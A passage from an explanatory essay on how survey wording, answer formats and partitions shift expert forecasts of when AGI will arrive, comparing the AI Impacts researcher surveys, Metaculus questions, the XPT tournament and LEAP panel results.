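- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living more than one year but less than ten
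- 69% for living more than ten years

The man must meet exactly one of these fates, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they total 164%. If a survey asked different experts about AGI arriving in the 2030s, the 2040s, the 2050s and so on, their probabilities could also total more than 100%.

Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the doctors did not take the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. The researchers had told the Tel Aviv doctors that others were judging different outcomes. They also gave medical students the same case with only two possibilities. One group put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and another put the chance of dying there at 21%. These add up to 99%, but the total should have been well above 100% if being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its probability.

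The probabilities people assign to two complementary answers don't always add up to about 100%, although support theory implies that they will. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100%.

### Equal shares for every option

When people know little about a set of possibilities, they tend to start by giving each the same probability. Fox and Clemen call this starting point the ignorance prior in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people then adjust it too little to reflect what they believe. People's answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence.

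*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such answers as a mixture of a person's support for an event and an even spread over the options. Suppose a forecaster really believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2040, but her answers are 60% belief and 40% even spread. The options on the form then change her answer:

| Options on the form | Share of options before 2040 | Her total for "before 2040" |
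|---|---|---|
| before 2040; 2040 or later, or never | 1 of 2 | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38% |
| before 2040; 2040–2059; 2060–2099; 2100 or later, or never | 1 of 4 | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 25% = 28% |
| before 2030; 2030–2034; 2035–2039; 2040 or later, or never | 3 of 4 | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 75% = 48% |

On the last form, her median date is only slightly later than 2040, although her beliefs are the same throughout.

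A question can suggest a partition, or a way to divide up the possibilities, without listing any options. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003, and Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of their studies with 603 Americans. They asked half the participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked the other half how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answer was 24% in the first group and 15% in the second, close to the 14% that an even split across seven days would give.

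The effects were weaker than in 2003, and some didn't appear. There was no reliable difference in a similar question about which of 30 company shares would rise the most, or in an experiment where people chose between a certain $10 and a bet on one of those shares. In 2003, the wording that suggested two possibilities had about doubled the proportion who took the bet, from 11% to 23%. In the replication, 21% took it with that wording and 24% with the other. Partition dependence is probably real, but its size in a new survey is hard to predict.

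### Fifty per cent and one in ten thousand

Some people write "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, in which implausibly many people answered 50. They attribute this to people's use of the phrase "fifty-fifty" to express ignorance. The excess occurred when respondents had to write down a percentage, and vanished when they could choose from explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, warn that taking such answers at face value leads to misreading them, and propose a way to redistribute the excess.

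A few people who answer 50% because they don't know can badly distort an average. If 80 people think an event has a 2% chance and 20 people answer this way, the mean is 11.6%. The median is still 2%, but it would jump to 50% if more than half the respondents did the same.

Percentages cause a different problem for people who think the chance is tiny. If a form accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) has to choose between 0, which means impossible, and 1, which is a hundred times too high. Even if the form accepts decimals, people who treat a scale as a guide to normal answers, as Schwarz's television viewers did, will probably hesitate to write a number so close to its end. This is a reason to expect lower estimates of the risk of human extinction when people answer in odds, such as "1 in 10,000". A printed scale that lists the possible answers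 may fix the excess of fifties, but it could make this problem worse unless it includes very small chances.

### Which effects replicate

Not every trivial detail of a questionnaire changes the answers. Of the 13 effects that Klein and colleagues tested, ten replicated consistently, including anchoring, the television scales and the difference between "allow" and "forbid". Two failed to replicate, with effects close to zero. The original studies had found that people gave more conservative opinions after seeing photographs in which an American flag appeared, and that a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions made people more supportive of the existing social system. A larger successor, *Many labs 2* (2018), confirmed only 15 of 28 published findings.

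The failed effects relied on pictures unrelated to the question, whereas the effects of scales, anchors and wording come from things respondents have to read to answer. That may be why these effects have held up better, although 13 effects are too few to establish a rule. Klein and colleagues also found that the size of an effect depended far more on which effect it was than on the country or on whether people took part online. This gives some reason to expect anchoring among AI researchers too, but none of the 36 samples consisted of them.

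### Knowledge, practice and feedback

People who already know the answer rely little on cues in the question. Someone who watches one half-hour programme every evening will report half an hour on any scale that includes it. Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. Expertise may also reduce the effect of implausible anchors. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a very precise asking price, such as €978,781.63, influences amateurs more strongly but can backfire with experts.

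Feedback probably helps most when it is quick and frequent. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on about 70% of such days. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the weather forecasters studied by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler know how much they know, while others should discount the confidence of the political experts studied by Philip Tetlock. People can tell which kind an expert is only by checking explicit statements of confidence against experience. The article also describes a 2005 survey in which experts judged how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. This was a one-off event, like the arrival of AGI, but the experts would know the outcome by 2008.

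Forecasters of AGI have had no such feedback, because no one has been able to compare repeated predictions with its actual arrival and correct their method. Superforecasters have practised on other subjects, and AI researchers can test their predictions of next year's benchmark scores, but neither kind of practice necessarily improves forecasts of an event that may be decades away. AI researchers know a lot about training models, but a question about "every task" also requires knowledge of nursing, plumbing and the cost of robots.

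Some respondents have firm opinions about AGI, which should make them harder to sway, but those opinions may not answer the question asked. Someone convinced that AGI will arrive in 2035 still has to decide what that implies for "every occupation" or "the 90th percentile professional", and may be thinking about it for the first time while filling in the form.

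## Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities: the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others forecast when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation (FAOL). In both groups, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and half gave years for fixed probabilities. Because respondents were randomly assigned to these versions, the surveys show that the question itself changes researchers' forecasts by decades.

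### Who answered

In the first two rounds, Grace's team wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and collected about 21,800 names. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

People who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also ran a trial in which they offered one small group $50 and another nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

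Most of the people they contacted still didn't answer, and those people may have had different views. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and that those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from other regions. If everyone had replied, the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier.

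The most recent round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Such researchers may know about systems that nobody outside their company has seen, and their absence could make the forecast dates too early or too late.

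### Four rounds of forecasts

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 usable answers concerned HLMI and 774 concerned FAOL. Grace and colleagues pooled the two formats to find the year in which each event reaches 50%:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

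The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio. For 2022, some articles give 2059 for HLMI, the date AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues later changed their code and cleaned the data more thoroughly, which moved the date to 2060.

The gap in years between the two forecasts has almost halved since 2022, but it has not shrunk relative to the time left. In 2022, HLMI was forecast to be 38 years away and FAOL 142 years away, or 3.7 times as long. In 2024, the forecasts were 18 and 74 years, or 4.1 times as long.

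### The wrong order

If occupations consist of tasks, HLMI implies FAOL, so FAOL should come no later. Respondents put it decades later in all four rounds.

The reversal doesn't come from the way Grace and colleagues process the answers, because it is already there in the raw numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers to each question in the 2023 survey:

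| Event | Fixed-years format | Fixed-probabilities format |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20, 90% after 50 |
| FAOL | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70, 90% after 100 |

The longest period is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL because of a mistake in an earlier round, which Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. The mean answer was 55% for HLMI within 40 years and 25% for FAOL within 50 years. The mismatch makes the reversal easier to see, because FAOL received less than half the probability despite having ten more years. Hundreds of people answered each version, so a gap of 30 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

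### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They list several possibilities, and their data allow a rough test of some of them.

An occupation may be more than a collection of tasks. A family doctor examines patients, prescribes drugs and writes letters, but she also decides which of these to do and takes responsibility if it goes wrong. If machines could do each task and still not be doctors, HLMI could come first without contradiction. But deciding what to do next is also a task, and both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. It is hard to say what else a doctor's work includes.

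The word "task" may still have affected what respondents pictured. It suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page or folding laundry, whereas "occupation" suggests years of varied work. Respondents who took "every task" to mean every short, well-defined task were estimating the date of an easier event than the definition describes.

Physical work could have a similar effect, if people think of it when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility on the strength of trial interviews, in which people talked through their answers aloud. The survey itself gives it little support. Before dating FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If they were worried about robots, they should have named plumbers and builders. The most common categories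 were these:

| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

None of the five categories is a manual trade, though healthcare and some jobs in sport and the arts involve plenty of physical work. The largest category contains the respondents' own profession.

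Some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced workers. Both questions ruled out this reading, but "full automation of labor" seems to describe an economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" seems to describe a machine. Sarma and colleagues misread it this way, so respondents spending a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire could easily have done the same. If they did, the two groups were forecasting different events, and FAOL should come later.

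However, adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole gap. If every FAOL respondent had misread the question and expected adoption to take four decades, as the electrification of American factories did, the gap in 2023 would have been 40 years instead of 69. They could have expected a longer delay for the last occupation, but more likely only some of them misread the question and something else also contributed.

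The questions that came before FAOL could well explain why respondents dated it later than HLMI. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated before giving a date for FAOL. They therefore had a hard-to-automate occupation in mind, and FAOL couldn't come before that occupation was automated. Respondents asked about HLMI had no such list and could extrapolate from what AI already did well.

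Respondents clearly distinguished between a typical job and the last one to be automated. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043 was 50% for retail salespeople and 2% for all occupations. This explanation also fits support theory, since naming a difficult occupation makes the reasons for "not yet" easier to think of. It doesn't assume that anyone misread the question, and it suggests that the FAOL respondents had thought harder about the word "every". Researchers could test it directly by asking some people about FAOL without the list, and others about HLMI after they had named the hardest task they could think of. If the dates moved closer together, the list would be at least partly responsible for the gap.

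Finally, only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". To give this explanation its best chance, suppose that a disruption would prevent all automation for good, and let $d$ be its probability. If HLMI implies FAOL, the probability of FAOL within 50 years must be at least the probability of no disruption multiplied by the probability of HLMI within 40 years:

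$$0.25 \ge (1 - d) \times 0.55$$

This gives a $d$ of at least 0.55. The calculation is only approximate because it treats the average answers as one person's beliefs, but researchers would have to consider a disaster for science more likely than not. If the disruption were milder and only slowed automation, they would have to consider it even more likely. Some respondents may well have had wars or bans in mind, but such fears are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

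These explanations can all be partly true. Until a study separates their effects, the gap is weaker evidence of a framing effect than its size suggests, because some of it may come from respondents picturing different events.

### Years or probabilities

The effect of the answer format is easier to interpret because both halves of the sample read the same definition. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with fixed years in the earlier rounds.

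The raw answers show the same pattern. The median answer was 20 years when the question fixed the probability at 50%, but 30% when it fixed the time at 20 years. The question about retail salespeople shows this too. A 50% chance by 2043 was the median forecast in the fixed-years format, but in the fixed-probabilities format it would have been later than about 85% of respondents' forecasts.

Anchoring on the numbers on the form is one possible cause. Another is that the fixed-probabilities format makes it hard to express doubt that HLMI will ever happen. Someone with that doubt can easily write 0%, 2% and 5% in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, they have to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, and unless they think of writing "never", they will probably name one that is too early. If this were the main cause, the fixed-years answers would be closer to what people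 believe, but no one has shown that this is the main cause.

For FAOL, the formats agree better at low probabilities. The median respondent reached 10% after 40 years in one format and 50 in the other. The definition seems to matter more here than the format. Researchers asked about HLMI with fixed probabilities typically put the 50% date in 2043, while those asked about FAOL with fixed years typically gave only a 10% chance by 2073.

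### From three answers to a pooled date

The answers in one format don't line up with those in the other, so Grace and colleagues pool the gamma curves that they fit to each person's three answers. The formula for such a curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\, du$$

$F(t)$ is the probability that the event happens within $t$ years. The number $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over more or fewer years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. A computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

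A respondent who gave the median answers for HLMI would have put its probability at 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. With $k = 1.6$ and $\theta = 15.5$ years, the curve comes within one percentage point of all three. It also implies probabilities she never gave, such as 24% within 10 years and 70% within 30.

Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, or odds of several thousand to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though, and the pooled result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

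The next step is to combine the curves. In this example, a sceptic and an optimist join the first respondent:

| Probability of HLMI | within 10 years | within 20 years | within 40 years | within 85 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 24% | 50% | 82% | 99% |
| Optimist | 63% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4% | 14% | 41% |
| **Mean** | 29% | 47% | 65% | 80% |
| **Median** | 24% | 50% | 82% | 99% |

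Grace and colleagues use the mean, which reaches 50% after about 22 years, giving a pooled date of 2045 for a survey in 2023. The median follows the first respondent's curve and reaches 50% after 20 years, in 2043. The gap is much larger at 80%, which the median reaches after 38 years and the mean after 85, because one sceptic in three keeps the mean low for decades.

Averaging the years themselves would let a few respondents distort the result, because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean time until FAOL reaches 50% probability is 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers would be enough to produce that mean.

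### The same answers with a different headline

Adamczewski's largest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question. He combined the answers to both with equal weight and used the median of the curves instead of the mean. His table compares the result with the earlier method:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
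| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the earlier method gives 2110 for FAOL, compared with the published 2116.) The same survey can therefore support both "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048" as headlines. Both are arithmetically correct, but the first leaves out everyone who answered about occupations.

Adamczewski worried that readers would quote the earlier HLMI date without the FAOL date published beside it. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported either date. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but his concern seems justified.

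He would also rather not give a single year, because experts spread their probability over a century or more. He recommends reporting the years in which the pooled probability reaches 20% and 80%, which can be shortened to "between 2048 and 2103". This shows that the forecast is uncertain, but people can easily overlook that the range leaves out 40% of the probability, half of it before 2048. They can also mistake it for the range of experts' opinions, which is much wider. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

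The range also depends on using the median. As in the example with the sceptic, the median makes a pooled forecast look more confident than the mean does. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether he pools the probabilities or the years. He would have liked to consider the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. But many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however confident the others are.

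Combining HLMI and FAOL is harder to defend than preferring a range. If FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, the combined date of 2073 mixes forecasts of two events and doesn't predict either. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely, and that anyone who objects to one combination should object to the other. But the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers are certainly about the same event, while the HLMI and FAOL answers may not be. Reporting both dates, each with its range, would avoid the problem and add only one line.

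### Whether researchers have an opinion about the date

In a footnote, Adamczewski mentions that purists might read the results more radically and say that experts' opinion about the date is "undefined or unstable", rather than that experts disagree about it. On this view, researchers have no forecast until they see the question, and would make up a different one if the question were different.

The format effect is good evidence for part of this. Someone who believed that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 would say so in either format, give or take a few years. Since the pooled wait doubled from one format to the other, many respondents can't have had such a number in mind. Some answers were inconsistent even within one question. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 196 people who gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which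 is impossible.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the newsletter writer Zvi finds contradictions elsewhere in the 2023 results. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything two years after HLMI. Zvi considers this absurd, because a machine that does everything better than a person, and works in a completely different way, would be vastly better from the first day. He is probably right about most tasks, but the answer isn't strictly inconsistent. HLMI arrives when machines surpass people at the last remaining task, and they might be only slightly ahead at that one for years.

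Researchers' answers still contain some information, including the order in which they expect machines to gain different abilities. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople long before they could replace everyone. They put installing the wiring in a new house 17 years away and solving a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away. Researchers who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates for HLMI than the rest, which would not happen if people were picking numbers at random. But the format effect shows that the exact year is unreliable. Grace and colleagues write that such effects suggest that even the pooled answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

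Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that their questions have stayed almost identical, so changes between rounds are informative even if the dates are wrong. Between 2022 and 2024, both forecasts moved earlier, from 2060 to 2042 for HLMI and from 2164 to 2098 for FAOL.

The format can't explain the move in 2023 either. Even the respondents who received fixed years, which led to later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 forecast, which combined both formats. The change in whom the team invited doesn't seem to be responsible, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the whole sample. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who received fixed probabilities and found that such a large difference would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.005$).

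Earlier changes are less clear. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier while the FAOL forecast moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers were especially hard to summarise. Adamczewski's charts of the 2023 data show that many respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 were close to 0%, many were close to 100%, and fewer were in between. When opinion is split like this, a few more sceptics in a small sample can move the pooled date by decades.

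A survey by another team supports the idea that the HLMI date was steady until 2022. In late 2019, researchers surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. Those the team contacted for the first time answered much like the researchers in the 2016 survey, so the date did not depend on which researchers happened to reply.

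But averages can be steady even when individuals' opinions aren't. If each person in two groups of a thousand picks a number from 1 to 10, the two averages will be much the same, although nobody has an opinion about the right number. Testing whether researchers have steady opinions would require asking the same people again a few weeks later, or asking each of them in both formats.

The size of the trend is also uncertain, because the gap between answers to the different questions isn't fixed. Between 2022 and 2024, FAOL moved 66 years closer and HLMI only 18. From 2022 to 2023, when HLMI moved 13 years closer, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have seen that AI was becoming more general, which would affect the date for "every task" more than the date for folding laundry. Or the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 may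 have changed their mood, which had more effect on distant dates because they had less to base those on. The surveys show that between 2022 and 2024 AI researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner, but they can't show which of these was the reason.

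## Comparing forecasts from different panels and platforms

Grace and colleagues could give random halves of one sample different questions. Nobody has done the same across the panels, websites and annual reports that publish dates for AGI, so these forecasts differ in who made them as well as in what they define. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sets three forecasts from 2026 side by side:

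| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich, *State of AI Report* | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab | 2028 |
| LEAP's experts | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 |

The 23 years between the first date and the last may partly reflect disagreement about AI, but Kokotajlo and LEAP's experts may disagree less than their dates suggest. A program that writes all of a lab's software could still be a long way from outperforming top professionals in every desk job. Benaich's forecast, "AGI 2027", can't be placed among the others because whether it comes true depends on the definition of AGI. When he grades it, he could call it right under Agüera y Arcas's definition even if AI made no further progress, but the AI Impacts definition of HLMI would also require machines that can do physical work, such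 as repairing a leaking pipe.

The two causes are easier to separate in pairs of forecasts where either the forecasters or the event stayed roughly the same.

### One website, two definitions

Metaculus opened two questions about general AI in January 2020. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, defines AGI as a single system that can do four things:

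- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

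The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. Metaculus now gives the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020).

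Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is the harder question. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to expose the machine. It also needs general robotic abilities, knowledge of many fields, and the ability to solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

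Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians for both questions in October 2022. The later rows come from copies of the Metaculus website:

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | under 6 years |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | about 4 years |

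By July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the easier question and 1,900 the harder one. The two groups are similar but not identical, because forecasters choose which questions to answer. Most of the gap between the forecasts probably comes from the definitions, but the number of years they account for clearly varies.

The gap narrowed because the forecast for the harder event moved eight years earlier, while the forecast for the easier one ended up where it had started. Forecasters may have decided that robots and broad expertise will follow quickly once a system passes the easier tests. The easier question also has conditions that better AI doesn't automatically satisfy. A company that trains on much of the public internet would struggle to show that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers, and it has little reason to test the model on an old Atari game. Between August 2025 and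 July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later even though AI improved quickly, so forecasters may have been predicting when somebody would run the tests.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, and too lenient because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas. A system could meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, while one that could do every remote job might fail the robotics requirement. Someone who wants to know when AI will replace office workers therefore can't treat the Metaculus date as either an earliest or a latest estimate.

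The forecasters' uncertainty about the harder question is larger than the gap between their forecasts for the two questions. In October 2025, the middle half of their combined probability for the harder question ran from October 2028 to June 2045, almost 17 years.

### Similar events, different forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four months. One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both groups answered the same question under the same rules, so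 the 14-year gap comes from differences between the groups. But at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question. Only nine of the experts specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046.

80,000 Hours lists the superforecasters' answer as a forecast on the Metaculus definition of AGI, but the tournament's version left out robotics and included the Atari game. Hadshar ranks it as more demanding than the easier Metaculus question and less demanding than the harder one. Superforecasters who shared the Metaculus crowd's views should therefore have answered somewhere between 2028 and 2040, the Metaculus dates for those two questions. They answered 2060, 20 years later than the date for the harder question. The ranking may not hold in every case, since a system could meet the harder Metaculus conditions without ever learning the game, but that one requirement can hardly account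 for a 20-year difference.

Over the course of the tournament, as participants discussed their forecasts, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

Superforecasters also disagree with each other. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 31% chance that by 2030 a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. The XPT's superforecasters had typically given a 5% chance of their version of advanced AI by 2035. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the difference. Samotsvety's members had also chosen to spend their time on AI, which probably explains another part.

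The same kind of selection affects other groups. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. A survey of such leaders will therefore give early dates even if everyone answers honestly.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, using almost exactly the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a pooled date of 2042. The 12-year gap partly reflects the use of different statistics, since the year by which half of respondents expect HLMI isn't the same as the year in which their average probability reaches 50%.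 If AI Digest asked for a year, that response format may also have made its date earlier, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

Two platforms can report different years even when their forecasters agree, because one reports a mean and the other a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* is a play-money market that uses the criteria of the harder Metaculus question. In April 2026 its mean forecast was 2036. A month earlier, the Metaculus median was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. A single forecast could produce a gap this large. If 2030, 2032 and 2046 were the only possible years and equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the mean 2036. The Manifold market also had few traders, so the four-year gap is poor evidence that the two crowds disagree.

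Past accuracy doesn't yet show which group's forecasts to trust. The AI Digest forecasters predicted AI's 2025 scores on several tests quite well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. 80,000 Hours notes that the XPT's superforecasters have already been wrong about how fast the computing power used in training would grow, which is a reason to suspect that 2060 is too late. But a group that is wrong about computing power in the 2020s can still be right about AGI, or the reverse.

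### The same forecasters, different events

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sent the participants a survey with other descriptions of advanced AI. The superforecasters' median answers, in the tournament and afterwards, were far apart:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A system passes the tournament's four tests | 50% by 2060 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
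| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 |

Linear interpolation between the two forecasts about Bostrom gives a probability of about 42% by 2070, three times the probability of cheap AI that can replace human labour. Both questions had the label "AGI". The survey took place after the tournament, and mostly after the release of ChatGPT, so any effect of timing should have raised its forecasts. Only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters who filled in the survey had answered the tournament's questions about dates. The survey, unlike the tournament, didn't reward accuracy, which may have made respondents less careful.

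Even the superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasting, gave answers that show signs of carelessness. They put the chance of growth of more than 15% at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The drop is small, but a cumulative probability can't fall over time.

Response format made a larger difference. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps. Respondents may have chosen "agree" to mean that AGI was a serious possibility, or they may not have applied the survey's definition to both questions.

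The relative effects of the definition and the choice of forecasters vary across these comparisons. In October 2022, forecast dates differed by about 12 years between Metaculus questions and by at least 20 years between Metaculus and the superforecasters. The definition mattered more among the superforecasters, who gave a 50% chance by 2060 under one definition and a 13% chance by 2070 under another.

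Comparing people's forecasts with their own earlier ones avoids much of the problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots forecasts by well-known researchers on one chart, using the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Its author admits that applying this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The chart is therefore more reliable for tracking changes in each person's forecast than for comparing who expects AGI first, provided that each person kept the same definition. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later, but everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

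### LEAP's median without its condition

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

The year 2050 is a conditional median, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. To find the overall probability for any year $t$, multiply the two parts:

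$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

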